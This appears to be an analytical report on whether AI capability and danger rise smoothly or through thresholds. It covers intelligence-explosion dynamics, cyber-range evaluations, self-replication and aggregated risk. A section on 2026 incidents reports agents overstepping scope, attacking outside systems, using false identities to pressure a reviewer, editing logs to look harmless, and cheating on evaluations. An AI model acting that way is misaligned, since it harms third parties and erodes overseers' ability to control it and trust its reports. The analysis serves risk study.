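By the end of the nine doublings with r = 1.39, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the formula held indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would happen, because something would stop the process first. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite. In one of his equations, a quantity that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but remains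 finite at all later times.

Even with r below 1, there could be a burst of progress, because full automation would itself enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands. If automation multiplied effective research effort just tenfold, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, progress would start five times as fast as before and then slow down. Efficiency would still double about eight times in the 17 months before progress returned to its old pace, almost as many doublings as in the example with r = 1.39. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters less in the first year or two than afterwards.

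### Whether AI research has passed the critical value

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which feedback would not overcome diminishing returns.

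The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when developers were rapidly adding computing power. Some software improvements, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The estimates could therefore credit software with gains that depended on extra chips. Chan and colleagues also give reasons the true value could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and one brilliant AI researcher might be worth more than a very large number of mediocre ones.

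Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough, while people still do much of the work. Under their condition, acceleration can sustain itself if the product of three quantities is above 1: the return to research effort, the boost that research effort gets from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better software. They set the return to research effort at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and the gain in capability at 6.5. The boost from AI must then be above 1/6.5, so each extra point on the capabilities index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

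The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

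These figures are very rough, and small changes to them can reverse the result. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number lowers the critical value to about 7% per point, below their 9%. They expect the boost from each extra point to keep growing, and METR says it can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

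In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that such an explosion, if it happened, would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten years of progress into that time.

### What the developers' own figures measure

AI companies publish figures that look like direct evidence of self-improvement. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings behind this second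 figure.

OpenAI's figures rise just as steeply. In a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces from an OpenAI report, the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents went from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the sharp rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That share may have started very small, since a rise from 0.1% to 10% would also be a hundredfold increase.

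All of these figures measure how much developers use AI. The critical value depends on how much that use speeds up research, which could be much less than one would expect from the usage figures. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes 60% as long as before.

More direct tests give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster, in which people had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up through 82 improvements. The AI models started from a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to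 calculate exactly when AI agents become*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to robots that help to pick apples but reach only the low-hanging fruit. Such agents could produce quick gains that soon run out.

### A threshold that is hard to see

Even if self-improvement has a critical value, it need not correspond to a particular level of capability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models it with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

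R = χa/σ.

Here a is the boost that an AI improvement could give later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and other bottlenecks, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on themselves if R is above 1. If a is 1.5, σ is 1 and half of the boost survives, R is 0.75. If a company reorganises its testing so that 80% survives, R rises to 1.2 with the same AI model.

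An industry can also pass the critical value when no single company has. Suppose each improvement at either of two developers leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but across both companies each improvement leads to 1.1 more, which measurements at a single company would not show.

The moment of crossing wouldn't be obvious either. In Chan and colleagues' model, nine doublings take about 35 months if λ is 0.05 above β and 47 months if it is 0.05 below. The two paths begin with the same 4.5-month doubling and separate slowly. Fast progress also doesn't prove self-amplification, since a company can speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel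 and share their results.

An acceleration could also end soon after it began. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and progress then stalls until AI can help with the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it is likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

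How smooth an acceleration looks from outside would depend on how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, so it rises by about 60% in three months. If progress became ten times as fast and developers still needed three months for each new model, efficiency would rise about a hundredfold between models. The public would then see a continuous acceleration as a series of jumps. Ord warns that jumps of this size would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate AI systems.

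## Whether smooth gains in ability produce smooth gains in danger

An AI system's capability does harm only through something else, such as a criminal who uses it or a network it can break into, so danger might not rise smoothly even if capability did. Grey and Segerie draw curves of risk that rise with capability, but they offer these curves as illustrations, not forecasts.

Danger could rise steeply because AI supplies the one thing an attack lacks, because a small advantage is enough to beat defenders, or because something harmful starts to spread by itself. Safeguards, better defences, limited access and slow adoption all counteract such a rise.

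### One missing component

Grey and Segerie describe AI as removing bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could do what used to take a team of experts. Suppose an attack needs five components and a group has four of them. A model that improves those four saves the group time but doesn't make the attack possible. Once a model can supply the fifth, the chance of success goes from zero to whatever the other four allow. If the group lacks two components, a model that supplies only one leaves the chance of success at zero, and anyone who tests it will find no effect.

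How abruptly the danger rises depends on how the model acquires the missing component. If the model's help works 10% of the time, then 20%, then 30%, the danger grows in proportion, so the risk curve stays flat for a long stretch and then bends upwards without jumping.

Chin classes the risk from biological and chemical weapons as "linear" because misuse leads directly to harm, without feedback loops. The term describes the chain of causes, not the shape of the risk curve. A linear chain can still have a sharp threshold, because if one necessary step is missing, no harm occurs until someone supplies it.

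In biology, it matters a great deal which component is missing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared the models' answers to biology and chemistry questions with those of people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, models have since far surpassed these experts in biology and are catching up in chemistry, but knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

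In a randomised trial in mid-2025, researchers gave 153 novices a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory and let only some of them use AI models. About 5% of the people with AI completed the whole series, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference of roughly one person. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI either doubling the completion rate or halving it. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

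If the novices mainly lacked practical skill, models could keep getting better at biology questions without changing this result, but a model that coached people well through the practical work might change it quickly. The trial is weak evidence about models released since, which may coach people better.

### A contest with defenders

Small advantages can decide a long contest. Suppose an attacker and a defender meet in a series of exchanges, the attacker wins each one with probability p, and the first side to get ten wins ahead wins the contest. The attacker's overall chance is

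P(attacker wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^10).

If p is 45%, the attacker wins the contest 12% of the time. At 50% the chance is even, and at 55% it is 88%. The steepness comes from the length of the contest, since the overall chance would equal p if a lead of one win were enough. Defenders can benefit from the same steepness, because a defence that brings p back from 55% to 45% cuts the attacker's chance from 88% to 12%. If both sides improve equally, the attacker's chance stays the same.

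AISI has measured the attacker's half of such contests in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be luck.

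The improvement was uneven across runs. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6. If every step had become a little more reliable, as in the formula for compounding steps, the unfinished runs should have got noticeably further too. It looks more as though the middle of the range is hard and the steps after it are fairly easy.

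Attackers can also get more out of a model by spending more on computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the 32-step range and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power a model used during the attack, with no sign of levelling off, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount of progress. A developer who tests a model on a small budget could therefore underestimate what it would do for an attacker with a larger one.

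These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

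A second test of the same models suggests a less abrupt change than the jump from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a different set of cyber tasks and found a sharp increase in capability. But GPT-5.6 Sol must have solved some of the tasks too, because the paper reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. Zero Energy is a single network whose difficulty happened to fall between the two models' abilities. A test with many targets of varying difficulty would probably have shown a steep slope instead of a jump.

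Even Zero Energy, which ran automated protection, had no security team watching the network or responding, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

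### Spread that sustains itself

The clearest threshold between ability and harm comes from things that copy themselves. Suppose a harmful program, or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, spreads from one computer to others, and each copy makes R more copies on average. The original makes R copies, those make R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

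1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

From R = 1 upwards, the sum has no limit.

| R | Expected total | Chance that the spread never dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | no limit | 0% |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% |

The last column assumes that the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. In practice, any spread would be limited because the number of computers is finite and people would respond.

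A small gain in ability can raise R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, above 1. If each copy lasts long enough to try 20 computers and succeeds on 4% of them, R is 0.8 and the expected total is 5 copies. If it succeeds on 6%, R is 1.2 and the spread can sustain itself. Expected harm rises steeply as R approaches 1, while the probability of unending spread stays at zero until R passes 1. That probability then rises continuously, so its curve bends sharply at the threshold but doesn't jump.

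Small outbreaks could warn people that R was approaching 1. If outbreaks averaged two copies, R would be about 0.5, and if they averaged ten, it would be about 0.9. This warning depends on R rising in small steps. If a single new model raised R from 0.8 to 1.2, outbreaks would go from small to self-sustaining within a month.

AISI has a benchmark called RepliBench for detecting early signs that models can replicate themselves. Success on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. This rise shows that one barrier to self-sustaining spread is getting weaker, but the success rate doesn't measure how close R is to 1. A model could pass 60% of the tests and still have an R of zero if it always failed at one essential step, or if operators deleted each copy before it could make another. A model that usually failed could also have an R above 1 if each copy could make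 enough attempts.

### What flattens the curve

Safeguards reduce how much of a model's ability reaches its users. Before running Zero Energy, AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so an ordinary customer would get much less help from the same models. Safeguards are harder to maintain on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training.

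Developers can also limit who may use a model, which delays the danger but doesn't remove it. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Fakti reports an official estimate that open-weight models comparable to the Astra models on cyber tasks may appear in 2027.

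Limiting access at first could make the eventual rise in danger steeper. If a few hundred approved testers had a dangerous ability for six months and somebody then published an open model with the same ability, millions of people could use it within a day. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with the new ability.

Defenders know much of what they need to do. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, monitor for intruders and practise recovering from an attack. He acknowledges that none of this is new. AI can help with some of it, since a system's owner can use the same models as an attacker to find weaknesses first.

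Attackers also take time to adopt new tools, though less than hospitals or banks do. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that AI gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The article also describes a November attack that disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but investigators had not finished their work.

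Falling attack costs fit the steady view better than a threshold. When attacks get cheaper, criminals can make more of them, and harm grows roughly with the number of attempts. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same money bought about two and a half times as many successful runs. If AI adds to harm mainly by lowering costs, the damage should rise quickly but without a jump.

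### Whether the incidents of 2026 are warnings

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly accessed outside systems without permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists several cases besides the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and accessed non-public files.

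AISI also had an incident, in July 2026, while testing seven models on cyber ranges with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

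Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The shares of runs with such an action (21%, 3% and zero) aren't valid points on a risk curve, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Unwanted behaviour can apparently spread between agents without any model copying itself.

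In several ways, these are the small accidents that Christiano's view predicts. The agents did limited damage, ordinary precautions stopped the worst attempts, and investigators could study what went wrong. Milder versions had come first. Earlier in July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. After somebody challenged it, the agent in the most serious case also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. If deception improves gradually, people should see clumsy attempts like this from systems too weak to get away with them. However, the agent deceived strangers, not the people running it.

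AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. It has since tightened its network controls and is introducing monitoring that can block unauthorised actions as they happen.

Later simulations, which involved no live systems, roughly measure the trend. AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. GPT-5.5 completed such an attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

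OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, while AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unauthorised activities, including completed attacks, at a higher rate. Both findings could be true, because completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. For example, a model that attempts an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 15% of those attempts completes an attack in 6% of runs. A model that attempts one in 35% of runs but succeeds in 80% of those attempts completes one in 28% of runs. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the higher rate AISI found was not limited to completed attacks. But it shows how harm could rise steeply while a model's inclination to misbehave stayed level or even fell.

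The incidents also reflect the design of the tests as much as the models. In a number of AISI's runs, the agent wrongly concluded from a faulty prompt that it had to go beyond the task's scope to solve it, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI points out that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. Better prompts and tighter controls might therefore make such incidents rarer even as models become more dangerous.

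Most importantly, a sharp threshold could still follow a run of accidents like these, as it does in Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn. Someone who starts at even odds, and thinks such incidents 90% likely on the steady view and 60% likely on the threshold view, should be only 60% confident in the steady view after seeing them. As far as AISI can tell, its agents misbehaved to finish their assigned task, whereas a system biding its time would not have shown such misbehaviour.

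### What small harms can't reveal about extreme ones

A record without disasters rules out only frequent disasters. After n independent runs without a serious accident, one can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below about 3/n per run. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a 0.3% chance of a serious accident in each run, or about 3,000 accidents in a million runs. The real uncertainty is larger because models may behave differently when they detect that they are in a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of its out-of-scope tests.

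Small accidents also give little information about how large the largest could be. Suppose 20 accidents each cost more than $1 million, and three of them cost more than $10 million. Accidents might become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, or ten times rarer. The first rule predicts that four of the 20 would pass $10 million and the second predicts two, so three is compatible with either. But the first rule predicts 32 times as many accidents above $100 billion as the second.

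More data would help to choose between those rules, but both depend on the assumption that the worst accidents arise in the same way as the small ones. A missing component, a contest that tips or an R above 1 would make that assumption false. No amount of data could test it directly for existential catastrophe, because nobody would be in a position to learn from the result.

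## Whether many separate thresholds add up to a smooth risk curve

One kind of danger could have a sharp threshold if AI gains the last component it needs, or if a small advantage tips a contest. But AI poses several kinds of danger, and breaking into a power grid takes different abilities from making a pathogen, manipulating voters or escaping a developer's control. If each danger has its own threshold at a different level of capability, total risk might rise in many small steps that approximate a smooth curve.

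People who assess AI risk treat these dangers separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has separate categories for cyberattacks, persuasion and uncontrolled AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which a model crosses the biological threshold if it can enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, and the cyber threshold if it can automate attacks that could cause critical damage. A model could easily reach one of these thresholds before the other.

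The total expected harm at capability C is

H(C) = Σ w_i × [C ≥ c_i],

where c_i is the threshold of danger i and w_i is the expected harm that it adds. The bracket equals 1 once capability has reached c_i, and 0 before that. A weight combines probability and severity, so a 1% chance of a million deaths has a weight of 10,000 deaths. Expected harms add up in this way as long as no harm counts twice, but probabilities don't. Ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, give a 65% chance of at least one.

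### Ten thresholds, arranged four ways

Suppose ten dangers each carry a tenth of the total harm, and their thresholds lie at 110, 120 and so on up to 200 on a capability index. Harm then rises in ten equal steps and never differs from a straight line by more than 10% of the total. With a hundred equal dangers spaced evenly over the same range, the difference would be at most 1%.

If the thresholds instead sit one point apart from 146 to 155, the total risk goes from zero to its maximum within 9 points, and one new model that adds ten points could cross all of them.

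In the next case, the thresholds are evenly spaced again, but the one at 170 accounts for 90% of the harm and the other nine split the rest equally. The total is only 7% at 165, after capability has passed six thresholds, and jumps to 97% at 170.

In the final case, the weights are equal again, and each crossing lowers all the remaining thresholds by 9 points. When capability reaches 110, the second threshold falls from 120 to 111. Crossing the second lowers the third to 112, and the tenth eventually falls to 119.

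| Capability | Evenly spread | Clustered | One dominant | Each crossing lowers the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 115 | 10% | 0% | 1% | 60% |
| 125 | 20% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 145 | 40% | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| 155 | 50% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| 165 | 60% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| 175 | 70% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If crossing one threshold lowered each remaining threshold by 10 points or more, crossing the first would trigger all the others at once. Total risk would then jump in a single step, even though no danger accounted for more than a tenth of it.

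There is some reason to expect AI dangers to interact like this. Grey and Segerie suggest that misuse could corrupt a model's training and so cause misalignment. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. But nobody has measured how far crossing one dangerous threshold lowers another, and how sharply the total risk rises depends heavily on that number. If each crossing lowered the rest by 5 points instead of 9, the whole rise would take 45 points.

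### Why language models improve smoothly

Researchers have used the same kind of sum to explain why a language model's average error falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) treats learning as acquiring many separate skills. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version in which the error is the total frequency of the skills the model hasn't learned. If a few skills are common, most are rare, and the model learns the common ones first, the error can fall smoothly while rare skills appear suddenly.

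*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) calculates how much the error drops each time a model learns a skill. If the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), learning that skill removes about α/k of the remaining error. If α is 0.5, learning the tenth skill removes 5% and learning the thousandth removes 0.05%, which is too small a drop to see on a graph.

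Risk may not follow this pattern. These models weight each skill by how often it comes up, so rare skills barely count. A language model rarely needs the skill of making a pathogen more contagious, but that skill could add more expected harm than a thousand common ones.

### Individual thresholds in toxicology

The US National Research Council report *Science and Decisions* (2009) describes how a population can respond smoothly to a chemical even if each person has a threshold. People differ in age, genes and health, so their thresholds differ, and the share who fall ill rises gradually with the dose. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 50 milligrams a day and a standard deviation of 10. A daily dose of 30 milligrams would make about 2% of people ill, 40 would make 16% ill, and 50 would make half ill.

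Varied thresholds alone don't make tiny doses dangerous. In this example, the first milligram would harm about two people in ten million. The committee explains that small doses matter when the chemical adds to something that is already making people ill. If everyone already absorbs the equivalent of 40 milligrams from other sources, one more milligram harms about an additional 2.5% of the population and two more harm about an additional 5%, so the extra harm is roughly proportional to the extra dose.

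Cybercrime resembles the case with background exposure. Many criminals already attack many organisations, and they need different amounts of help to succeed, so a slightly better model should slightly increase the number of successful attacks. Biological attacks are closer to the case without background exposure, because few groups attempt them and most may be far from succeeding. The analogy does not hold for extinction. There is only one humanity, so the relevant curve is the response of a single individual, which can have a sharp threshold.

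The committee also reports that when animals received two chemicals, each at a dose with no observed effect on its own, the combination caused significant harm. AI evaluators could miss a similar combined effect if they tested hacking and persuasion separately. A model might be unable to break into a bank's systems with either skill alone, but still manage it by tricking an employee into revealing a password and using that to hack in.

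The low end of a dose-response curve is hard to check. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam, 2009) examines the committee's proposal to estimate it from log-normal distributions of people's sensitivity. The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of distribution. A log-normal curve can match the bell curve above at both 40 and 50 milligrams, but at 20 milligrams the bell curve predicts more than sixty times as many illnesses.

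For much the same reason, scientists still dispute whether low doses of radiation are harmless. US regulators assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level, while critics propose a threshold or even a benefit from small doses. Suppose 40% of people get cancer anyway and a small dose adds one case per 10,000 people. A study would need nearly 200 million people in each group to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. But if 100 million people received that dose, it would cause 10,000 cancers. The physicist Jan Beyea calls this contrast between a minor risk to each individual and the total number of cancers in an exposed population one of the biggest paradoxes of the debate. He also argues that a threshold below 0.1 sieverts would be irrelevant to future nuclear accidents, because people's medical doses already exceed it.

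Likewise, if the harm from some use of AI is too small to detect, that doesn't show that a threshold exists.

### Whether abilities rise together

The sum above puts every danger on one scale of capability, which makes sense only if the underlying abilities rise together, as they largely do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 tests and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests rank models identically. The median is 0.68 for tests from different categories and 0.79 for tests from the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests.

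Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend over time from 19 models' scores on five tests. This reduced the share of variation explained by one factor from 90% to 77%, so abilities were still correlated after accounting for the models' age. On a set of four tests, the share was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers introduced models specialised in reasoning. The 64% figure comes from only four models.

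Even when scores on different tests are strongly correlated, a model can be more dangerous in some areas than in others. At a correlation of 0.73, about a quarter of the models that beat the median on one test fall below it on another, if scores follow a bell curve. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) predicts held-out scores much better with four skills than with one. It estimates that by late August 2026 the best models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and were about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, but still trailed experts on abstract puzzles. These estimates are shaky because only 6% of possible model-test pairs have a score.

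Abilities can also diverge within a single domain. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, for chemical and biological misuse. Knowledge rose within every model family, while defences against misuse diverged and the severity of harmful answers stayed within a narrow range. A graph of biological knowledge alone would therefore misrepresent biological danger.

The shape of the risk curve also depends on why abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, so a sudden leap in it could cross several dangerous thresholds at once. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and many abilities improve together because customers want them all. Developers could then leave out a dangerous ability,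 or cross its threshold early by investing in it. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second pattern in the scores, which is that Anthropic's Claude models tend to do well on tasks that require acting on a computer but worse on vision and advanced mathematics.

These correlations cannot show where a threshold lies. Even if all abilities were perfectly correlated, the dangers could begin at ten widely spaced capability levels or all at nearly the same level.

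### When one outcome outweighs the rest

The smoothness of the total depends even more on how the risks are weighted. Suppose AI brings a 10% chance of a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people, a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million, and a 0.1% chance of extinction, which would kill about 8 billion. The expected deaths are 1,000, 500,000 and 8 million. Extinction is the least likely of the three but accounts for 94% of the expected deaths, and counting future generations would raise its share further.

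Extinction dominates the total only if its probability is high enough, and nobody can measure that probability. If it were one in a million, extinction would contribute 8,000 expected deaths, less than 2% of the total, and the pandemic would dominate instead. Two people could therefore agree on every threshold and still disagree about whether the total has one big step. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert describes dangerous capabilities as low-probability but high-impact risks, while another says they already cause severe harm.

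Separate causes of extinction also do not add equal steps to the total risk, because humanity can go extinct only once. If one system could already cause extinction with near certainty, a second route would add almost nothing. But if each route carries a small chance, their contributions nearly add up, and many of them could make even the risk of extinction rise fairly smoothly. This requires several routes that contribute similar amounts of risk and have thresholds far apart.

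Expected risk can also rise in a straight line if there is a single threshold in an unknown place, but the evidence along the way should be different. Halfway through the capability range, a world with ten evenly spaced thresholds would have crossed five and should have seen some of the harm, whereas a world with only one threshold may have seen none.

### A step on any axis

How evenly the thresholds are spaced depends on the scale used to measure capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that tests can put AI models in roughly the right order but can't establish how much better one is than another. The intervals on Epoch AI's index, for example, depend on an assumed formula for converting scores into capability. If time horizons measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before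 it.

A risk curve that rises gradually on one scale can look almost like a step on another. If the time horizon doubles every 5 points, as before, each of the ten evenly spaced thresholds requires tasks four times as long as the one before it. On a graph with task length on a linear horizontal axis, the first five thresholds fall within the first 0.1% of the distance to the tenth, so half the harm seems to arrive almost at once.

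Changing the scale used to measure capability doesn't change the size of a jump in risk. If one danger accounts for 90% of the total harm, crossing its threshold adds that 90% on any scale that keeps models in the same order. Whether thresholds look clustered, however, depends on the scale. It is more useful to ask how many thresholds a new model crosses, or how many months pass between crossings, because these determine how much time people have to respond.

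A smooth curve fairly describes the total risk from harms such as fraud and ordinary cybercrime, where many attackers and victims have different thresholds and no single crossing accounts for much of the damage. It would also fairly describe AI risk as a whole if the largest danger made up a small share of the expected harm, each new model crossed only a few thresholds, and crossing one did little to lower the others. The total is a poor guide for anyone who attributes most of the expected harm to extinction by a single route. Below that route's threshold, the curve would mainly track lesser harms, and its gentle slope would not show how close the threshold was.

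## What climate tipping points and risk diagrams offer as models

Climate scientists have long studied a danger that combines gradual damage with possible thresholds. A little more warming makes heatwaves slightly worse, but at some point it could also start the collapse of an ice sheet. Researchers list the parts of the climate that could tip and estimate a threshold temperature for each. They show the overall danger with a burning-ember diagram, in which the colour of a bar deepens as the temperature rises.

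### Parts of the climate that could tip

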